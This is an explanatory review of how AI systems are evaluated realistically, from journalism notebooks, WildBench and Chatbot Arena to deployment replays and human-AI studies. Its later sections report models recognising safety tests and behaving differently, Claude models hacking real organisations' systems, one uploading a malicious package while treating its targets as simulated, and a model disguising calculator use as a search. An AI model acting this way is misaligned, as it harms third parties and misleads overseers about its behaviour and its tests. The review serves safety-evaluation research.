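For its story, MuckRock wanted to know which US government agencies used AI to handle public records requests. It had collected reports in which agencies describe how they handle these requests, and volunteers had read the reports and recorded the answers. The notebook gives a model each report and asks for the year, the agency, whether the agency used AI or machine learning, and any passage describing that use, then compares the model's answers with the volunteers'. One of the three notebooks also checks how models respond where the human reader had written "unsure".

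Each notebook states the circumstances it covers, such as internal use and unstructured text. The prompt and the list of models sit in separate blocks of code, so a journalist can change them without breaking the rest.

The notebooks work, and the researchers have published sample scores from one of them. Their main result is the design, though, and they don't recommend a model for journalism. They showed a notebook to practitioners in an online session but did not follow a newsroom using one on a story.

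The main obstacle was getting suitable data. Several workshop participants were willing to share internal material for research, for example to test summaries, but none of their organisations would allow it in a public benchmark. The researchers therefore had to use published investigations, and only a small fraction of the public data for this task came with answers that reporters had checked. The benchmark could also cover only finished stories, although participants wanted to check models while still reporting a story. The researchers had to infer prompts from published descriptions of how each story was made.

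A narrower task avoids much of this trouble. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested 13 models on labelling the sources in news articles. According to Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale*, the test has 646 reference annotations across 43 articles, and the data and code are public. The models work from the articles, so no newsroom has to share its files. But the test covers only one task on finished text, and does not measure other work such as searching a confidential archive.

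### Turning experts' use cases into test scenarios

Two projects from 2026 try to develop a repeatable way to turn experts' knowledge into test items. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, worked with 17 experts from the American financial sector. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, gave the experts a one-page worksheet and discussed it with them in meetings of about an hour.

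Whoever fills in the worksheet describes the use case, sector, users, intended outcomes, expected benefits and harms, and measures of success. The worksheet separates direct users, such as a loan officer, from indirect users, such as the loan applicants affected by the system's output. A test built only around the loan officer's convenience would not measure the effects on applicants.

The experts supplied six use cases, including writing credit memos, filing reports of suspicious activity and supporting call-centre staff. All six were internal. Nobody proposed a system that customers would use themselves, where a mistake would reach them most directly. This may be because, as several experts said, the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers.

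The researchers then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, expand the six use cases into 107 scenarios for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The model first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a short story and a goal for the testers for each scenario. Two team members reviewed the output at every stage.

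This produces far more test material than the journalists' three notebooks, but experts contributed less of it. They named the broad uses and a model wrote most of the details, whereas the notebooks contain real documents that reporters had to work through. Choong and colleagues sought more experts for a final review and wrote a list of questions for judging whether a scenario is ready to use. They had not yet formally tested that list with experts or run an evaluation with the scenarios.

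*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) keeps the experts involved for longer. Experts first draw up an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, and then help set out what the system should and shouldn't do in its intended setting. One example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. The requirement that it "must not increase transmission risk" is too vague to check, so it has to become several criteria that a single reply can pass or fail. One is that the chatbot must ask about someone's vaccination status if it doesn't know it.

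Experts weight each criterion by how much harm a failure could do. Forgetting to ask about vaccination would count for much more than forgetting to ask for a name. The experts also approve the test plan before the test runs and judge at the end whether the evidence was sufficient. The method measures coverage, the weighted share of the criteria that the test exercised.

That figure makes it harder for a company to test one part of a field and claim to have covered all of it. But it only measures coverage of what the experts wrote down, so a test could reach 100% and still omit a situation that none of them imagined. A panel of experts is very unlikely to have come up with "oven set to thanks?", the clipped question from VizWiz.

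### Practitioners shape the test but don't work with the system

In the workshop and in both of these methods, practitioners help decide what a good answer is, but nobody uses the system for their own work during the test. The journalists said they often judge output by its "vibe" and rewrite their prompts until they are satisfied. The MuckRock notebook instead applies one prompt to every report and scores the output, so its score doesn't measure how well a reporter rewords a request or how long they spend checking.

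If a model handles 95 out of 100 reports correctly, a reporter who doesn't know which five are wrong may still have to read all 100. A model that gets 92 right but reliably flags its doubtful answers could save more work. The uncertainty measure is a step towards testing this, but finding out how much time each model saves would require reporters to use both.

The notebooks do better than a plain benchmark on both axes of Liao and Xiao's map, because their documents come from real reporting and journalists' values guided the scoring. But no study has checked the notebooks against downstream use by comparing their scores with how well or how quickly reporters work with the same models. A newsroom could do this without publishing confidential material by scoring several models with a notebook, having its reporters use them on current stories, and reporting only whether the two rankings agree.

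## Tests built from logged conversations

The journalists' notebooks use real documents, but the researchers had to infer the prompts. Usage logs, the stored records of real conversations between people and a deployed system, contain the actual prompts, so several groups have built tests from them. De Vries and colleagues noted in 2020 that questions from search-engine logs were authentic but came without follow-ups. Chat logs contain both authentic questions and their follow-ups.

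In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued for this approach by examining earlier tests of open-ended questions. AlpacaEval, a popular set of 805 tasks, included "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. ArenaHard used 500 questions from visitors to a website called Chatbot Arena, but over 57% of them were about coding, so a test built from real questions can still be lopsided.

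### A free chatbot in exchange for transcripts

WildBench's tasks come from WildChat, a log of conversations with two free chatbots that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) put on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI programs. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second message that the researchers could publish their data. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details. They withheld 14,743 conversations from the public release for use in WildBench, so that developers couldn't train their models on the test.

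These people wanted something from the chatbot and used their own words, but they were an unusual group. Zhao and colleagues think most worked in or around IT, and that the anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. At least one of two automatic filters flagged about a tenth of the users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Paruchuri and colleagues suspected the opposite effect, that people hold back when they know their chats will become public. Both effects could occur, since someone might write erotica on such a site but never mention a diagnosis.

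The content of a test built from logged conversations depends on which log is used. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, compares WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about a million conversations. WildChat has a distinct cluster of conversations in which people write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has one about chemistry.

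### How WildBench selects and scores tasks

Lin and colleagues reduced the log to 1,024 tasks in five steps:

1. They removed messages shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, toxic conversations and anything not in English.
2. They removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device.
3. Three language models rated each task's difficulty on a five-point scale. The researchers dropped tasks that all three rated "easy" or "very easy".
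4. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks so that the mix of task types resembled WildChat's.
5. Human reviewers removed requests that made no sense.

Every remaining task is something a person asked for, but the filters favour long and difficult requests. The average message has about 980 characters, six times as many as in AlpacaEval. The first step would have removed many of the short questions in VizWiz. Removing easy tasks makes sense for ranking models, because a question that every model answers well doesn't separate them. But it also means that a WildBench score doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets a good answer.

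Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Lin and colleagues had two language models write a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, and people then reviewed the checklists. One user asked for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with facts and references to ancient Indian history. The checklist covers the length, style, facts and references.

GPT-4-Turbo then uses the checklist to grade replies in two ways. For the WB-Score, it marks each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers subtract 5 from each mark and double the result, so an 8 becomes 6 and a 3 becomes −4, then average over all tasks. For the WB-Reward, GPT-4-Turbo compares each reply with those of three fixed models. A much better reply earns 1 point, a slightly better one 0.5 and a tie 0, and worse replies lose the same amounts. Because language models tend to favor long replies when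 judging, a slight win can count as a tie if the winning reply is much longer.

Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that model judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick those answers. This is a concern for WildBench, where a GPT-4 model graded other GPT-4 models, but the ranking hardly changed when Lin and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges.

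WildBench also compares its results with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. WB-Reward had a correlation of 0.98 with the Arena's ratings across the top six models, and 0.97 across all 14. These figures are based on few models, but WildBench seems to reproduce the Arena's ranking with a small fraction of the effort. The correlations don't show whether either ranking reflects what users need. The person who wanted the G20 essay, for example, never saw the new replies and had no say in the checklist.

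### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, so the person who asked also judges the answers. But visitors usually vote right after reading, before they could find out whether the advice worked, and some may type a trick question just to see which model gets it wrong.

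Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each language model a strength, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose model A wins three votes for every one it loses to model B, and B does equally well against model C. A is then three times as strong as B and nine times as strong as C, so it should win 90% of its votes against C, even if the two have never been compared. The Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a points scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

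The method assumes that strengths are consistent in this way, that a chain of comparisons connects every pair of models, and that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs.

### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the Arena's practices violated this last assumption. Developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and then publish only the best one's score. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

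A score based on a limited number of votes contains some luck, so a company that picks the highest of many scores will tend to pick a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, an AI company. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. (Both lead authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.)

Arena replied that the two scores were within the margin of error, that any developer may test several versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues ran simulations and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers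 had chosen that amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrive.

The margins of error in the Cohere experiment were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about ten. If ten identical versions were scored with this much random error, the best score would on average be about 15 points too high. Luck alone therefore can't explain a gain of 100 points, and the versions would also have to differ in how much voters like them.

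In that case new votes would not remove the advantage. Arena says there is nothing wrong with it, because helping developers find their best model is part of what a good benchmark does. That is reassuring only if voters prefer the model that would serve users best, and Meta's Llama 4 entry gives some reason to doubt that they do. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the publicly available version for separate testing. Willison also complained that their first response to Singh and colleagues ignored the scores that companies had never published.

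Access to the Arena's data may also help a developer tune a model to Arena voters. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of this data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much live votes would change. The concern is still reasonable, since ArenaHard's questions came from the Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warned that models might overfit to the formats and subjects popular there.

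### Where these tests stand in 2026

The last leaderboard in WildBench's paper dates from September 2024, with GPT-4o in first place, and is now out of date. The WildChat data is also old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) still draws its 100,000 conversations from the original release, in which people talk to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A larger release runs to July 2025, but the later data has huge spikes in traffic that don't look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part before September 2024. Old logs miss new topics, and they also miss changes in how people use newer models. Lin and colleagues noticed that people wrote longer requests once GPT-4-Turbo could handle them, so what people ask depends partly on what current models can do.

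The Arena doesn't have this problem because visitors bring new questions every day. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. A released model's score now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses lucky early scores, but the other versions' scores remain unpublished. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently.

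In July 2026, Arena also introduced a ranking that combines preference votes with checks of the factual claims in models' replies. The checks have a default weight of 25%, which Arena considers enough to keep an inaccurate model from the top. The ranking partly addresses the weakness of thumbs-up ratings.

A larger change came in June with Agent Arena, which tests models that use tools to carry out whole jobs, such as building a website. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and records whether users approve of the result, praise it or complain, and whether the model acts on their corrections. Random assignment lets Arena attribute differences in these outcomes to the model. In one week, users submitted 160,480 tasks.

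Such signals can also mislead. One measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while one that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the rule in September 2026 so that getting things right the first time also counts, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### What people ask for and what benchmarks cover

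Logs can also show which uses existing benchmarks neglect. *Position: Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, analysed 2 million prompts. Personal tasks that take some everyday creativity, such as writing an email or a social media post, were among the most common requests. The paper finds that current benchmarks match these uses poorly, and argues that this matters because models could fill people's communication with formulaic text or give bad advice.

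Writing also appears to be common in WildChat, where 61.9% of a sample of English conversations involved creative writing or help with writing, and only 6.7% involved coding. WildBench roughly keeps WildChat's mix of task types, though its difficulty filter probably removed many requests for simple emails.

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) drew on usage logs and a survey of Danish workers to identify six common uses of models: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and finding information. They found suitable benchmarks for four of the six, and Google's Gemini models did best on those benchmarks in 2025. Even a suitable benchmark may test a different task under the same name, like the news summaries in Liao and Xiao's email example.

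Neither study settles how much testing each use needs. A developer might reasonably test rare questions about drug doses more thoroughly than common requests for birthday messages, because a mistake about a dose would do more harm.

### Summarising conversations without reading them

AI companies hold far larger logs than WildChat, and some have built safety tests from their own traffic, but they can't simply publish users' conversations. Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the main stages. A language model first notes what each user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio then groups similar requests, writes a summary of each group, and removes groups with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, another model grades each summary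 from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. Staff might see that many people want help writing to their landlords, but not who asked or what they wrote in their chats.

Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details might still pass through several stages, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack designed to extract private information from Clio's output.

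These summaries help a benchmark designer decide how many items to include on each subject, but they can't supply the items. "Will this drug work for my condition?" might become "questions about treatments", which loses the leading wording that made the message a hard test. Removing small groups also removes unusual requests, some of which a test may need.

### Why a logged follow-up can't fairly test another model

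Even a complete transcript loses something when researchers use it to test a new model. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write an email telling her landlord she is moving out in March. The chatbot writes three polite paragraphs and adds a request for the deposit. She replies, "Shorter, and leave out the deposit." Researchers then want to test a different model on this conversation.

Testers could give the new model the whole transcript and have it answer the second message, which is how WildBench handles earlier turns. But the new model then has to edit another model's draft, when in real use it would have edited its own. If its own first draft had been short and hadn't mentioned the deposit, the user would have had nothing to complain about.

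Alternatively, the new model could answer the first message itself and then receive her logged reply. If its draft doesn't mention the deposit, her instruction to leave it out makes no sense. A simulated user could write a new reply instead, but that would bring back the problems seen in τ-bench.

Arena has some direct evidence of this problem. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into votes between two models partway through. Both models then continue a conversation that neither may have started. In May, Arena reported that models did better when they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. It now estimates this advantage and corrects for it in the ranking. The correction removes the average effect, but it can't show how the user would have responded to a different first reply.

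Logged follow-ups also have a selection effect, because users write many of them in response to an inadequate first reply. Follow-ups from WildChat therefore partly reflect the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a benchmark that reuses them tests newer models on repairing the older models' work.

### Adding context to vague questions

The first message in a log doesn't depend on an earlier reply, but it often leaves out the writer's situation. One WildChat user wrote "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". A judge reading the log has to guess whether the user wanted to know if this was wise, what to pay or how to get the engine started.

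Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, propose adding the missing context to vague queries. Their example is "Is coffee good for you?", where a reply praising its antioxidants could be a bad answer for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each query, such as whether the user has high blood pressure, along with several possible answers. They then chose one answer to each question, so every query came with a consistent description of the user and what they wanted.

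The researchers started with 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, and kept 1,881 that three models all judged to need context. They compared pairs of models under three conditions. Nobody saw the context, or only the judges did, or the judges and the competing models both did. For GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, the judges preferred each model in these shares of cases, with ties making up the rest:

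| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 40.2% | 48.8% | 39.1% | 53.0% |
| Judges only | 40.9% | 50.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Judges and competing models | 52.8% | 33.0% | 68.1% | 31.8% |

The human judges preferred Gemini without context and GPT-4o when everyone had context. They also reversed their preference between Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large, but they preferred Claude-3.5-Sonnet to Llama-3.1-405B under all three conditions. They rated only 100 queries per pair, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

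When only the judges had the context (the middle row), people still preferred Gemini's replies. Their preference reversed once the models had it too, which suggests that GPT-4o was better at using information about the user. A benchmark of questions without context doesn't measure this ability, though a product with stored memories and past chats depends on it. Context also raised agreement by about 3 to 10 percentage points among model judges and typically 3 to 5 among people, though most of the increases among people were not statistically significant.

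The added context is plausible but not known to be true. People who checked a sample considered about 90% of the answer sets realistic, but nobody knows whether the person who asked about coffee had high blood pressure. Only the original user could supply the real context, and WildChat's users are anonymous. Other researchers have used WildChat histories as sock puppets, which are artificial user histories that imitate personalization, but these also belong to someone other than the person asking the question. Adding context also gives the model information that a real user might not think to mention, so it doesn't test whether the model would have asked for it.

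## Safety tests that look like real use to the model

The arguments for realism so far have been about who users are, what they want and how they word their requests, but another is about the model. Safety tests are meant to measure how often a model will deceive people, produce forbidden content or take actions nobody authorised. If a model recognises such a test and changes its behaviour, its score is a poor guide to what it will do in ordinary use.

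Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The term need not imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential*, for example, treats how much a prompt looks like a test as one more input that affects what a model does.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or they can ask the model whether a conversation is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls what these methods measure unprompted and prompted evaluation awareness, respectively. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in all six models studied.

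Models recognise tests more often than they mention it. *The Evaluation Differential* cites Anthropic research that found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

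Anthropic's own document on the model, from November 2026, reports a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. 43% scored 6 or more, meaning that recognising a test appeared to have shaped a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. The 43% is arguably more worrying than the higher figure, since a model can consider that it is in a test and then carry on as usual.

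cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, models misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested. That is the pattern people usually fear, in which a model behaves better because it suspects a test.

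Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse. They studied six OpenAI models working as agents on long tasks, during which they may meet a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Its success rate shifted substantially in one direction when it was given the correct objective and in the other when it was given an incorrect one. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of coding skill might continue despite a warning.

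Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. Prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised the rate further.

### Models that took real systems for a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. According to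 Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository in one of the four cases.

The models had been misinformed, which partly excuses them, but Anthropic judged that they had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

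A separate incident at AISI is harder to excuse. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

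A model's statement that "this is only a test" may be a rationalisation, and testers who believe it could dismiss a real fault. Järviniemi and colleagues advise counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved the newer models or those models had recognised the test.

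### Which safety claims survive

*The Evaluation Differential*, published in May 2026, examines what a developer can still claim after a test that the model may have recognised. The paper considers construct and ecological validity but focuses on inference validity, which concerns the conclusions a result can support.

Its central quantity is the difference between how often a behaviour occurs in settings that look like tests (P_T) and in settings that look like ordinary use (P_D):

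ED = P_T − P_D

Suppose a model schemes, meaning it secretly works against its developers' intentions, in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use will stay below 10%. If other evidence indicates that models scheme 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, then ED is −0.20. The rate in use is then 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

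How much survives depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Example | If behaviour differs between test and use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | The model can deceive a user | Stands for the conditions of the test |
| Upper bound | It deceives users in use no more often than in the test | Stands if the test is known to provoke deception |
| Frequency | It deceives users 5% of the time | Weakens to a rough range or a direction |
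| Threshold | It deceives users less than 10% of the time | May be false, as in the scheming example |

If nobody can measure the difference, the paper treats any claim as weakened until someone does.

Running a test more times doesn't help. A tester who mixes test and real-use settings equally and reports only the average would give 50% to a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use. A model that behaves well half the time in both settings would get the same score, although the first model is far more dangerous to release.

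The paper therefore proposes an audit in which testers write down the exact claim, repeat the tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use, and remove suspected clues one at a time to see which matter. The audit produces a narrower claim rather than a new score. So far the paper has applied it only to published incidents, without new measurements, and all of them lacked the comparison with ordinary use. Making that comparison is the hard part, because nobody has seen the model in use before its release.

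### Replaying recent conversations with a new model

OpenAI has a way to estimate the missing number. It builds tests from production conversations, meaning those that people have had with a model already in its products. After a first blog post on the idea in 2025, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described the full method in June 2026:

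1. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model grades each reply against a fixed list of known problems, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
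5. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

If someone has sent ChatGPT three messages about a tax form, for instance, the new model might receive the conversation through the third message and write the next reply. Everything the model sees comes from ordinary use. The method tests a single reply, so it avoids giving the model later messages that the user wrote in response to a different model, but it can't show how a bad reply would have affected the rest of the conversation.

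The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats.

To find out whether the replays looked real, the researchers compared them with real conversations and with traditional tests on three measures, all using GPT-5.2:

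| Measure | Real use | Replays | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When the model mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

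On these measures, the replays are far closer to real use than the traditional tests. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style, which this comparison doesn't test.

### How the forecasts compared with the rates after release

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. They made forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all these forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

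Williams and colleagues compared replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the existing tests did so in seven.

A simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, did better. For GPT-5.4, replays were closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors replays, though, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

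Still, assuming that nothing will change can never reveal a new problem. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", where the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so this one success is encouraging but weak evidence that the audit works.

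Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, which they had since partly fixed. They estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer deciding on a release would want that estimate confirmed on the next model.

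Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that change. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be realistic, but the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict, as happened in the hacking incidents. The researchers instead had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. However, the judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, and a convincing response may still differ from the one the real tool would have given.

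### Rare failures, new uses and outside testers

Replays are best at measuring common problems. OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI therefore still uses tests that deliberately provoke failures. It has also built tests from incidents during its internal use of a model, and reports that models that improved on these tests later behaved more safely in use.

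Old conversations also can't contain uses that don't exist yet. People may bring different requests to a more capable model or to one with new tools. Companies have probably not yet put models to work on the most dangerous tasks, so testers have no conversations to replay and must invent the situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* suggests that a model with some knowledge of how people use it could then reasonably suspect a test. Some evaluation awareness may be unavoidable in these cases, however well testers disguise the format.

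Researchers outside the company can't repeat OpenAI's tests because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the public WildChat logs as a substitute. Although the logs were two to three years old, forecasts based on them were within about three times the real rate on average. In the study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts were least reliable for agents, which can do the most damage. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents than for the rest.

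Only OpenAI could check these forecasts, because only it knew the real rates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. With access to user conversations, they could run the replays themselves and check the forecasts after release.

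## People working through set tasks with a chatbot

Researchers can give people a task, let them work on it with a chatbot, and score the result that the person and the model reach together. This shows what people do with the model's answers, which a replayed conversation can't show because it ends with the model's reply.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) suggested measuring how well a person and a model perform together, for example on programming tasks. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want the whole field to move in this direction. They object that ordinary benchmarks compare a model working alone with a person working alone, which encourages developers to build replacements for people. They would instead measure how much more a person achieves with the model. They propose measuring, among other things, the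 quality of the result, what the person learns, whether the person relies on the model to the right degree, and how well the two recover from misunderstandings.

Testing with real participants is expensive. To limit the cost, Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone benchmarks for screening, use simulated users while developers refine a product, and bring in real participants as it approaches release. They also accept that some systems, such as driverless cars, need thorough standalone testing.

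The case for scoring people and models together depends on whether a model's score on its own predicts how well people do with it. If it does, the cheaper test of the model alone is enough. The case doesn't depend on how much benchmarks influence what companies build, which is hard to show.

### Where the health conversations broke down

The health study by Bean and colleagues, first released as a preprint in 2025, tested this. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

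People with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people without one. The control group named a relevant condition in 47.0% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for people using a model and 94.9% for the models alone. The models alone did much worse on the level of care, the decision that matters most to a sick person. They were right in 56.3% of cases, while people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

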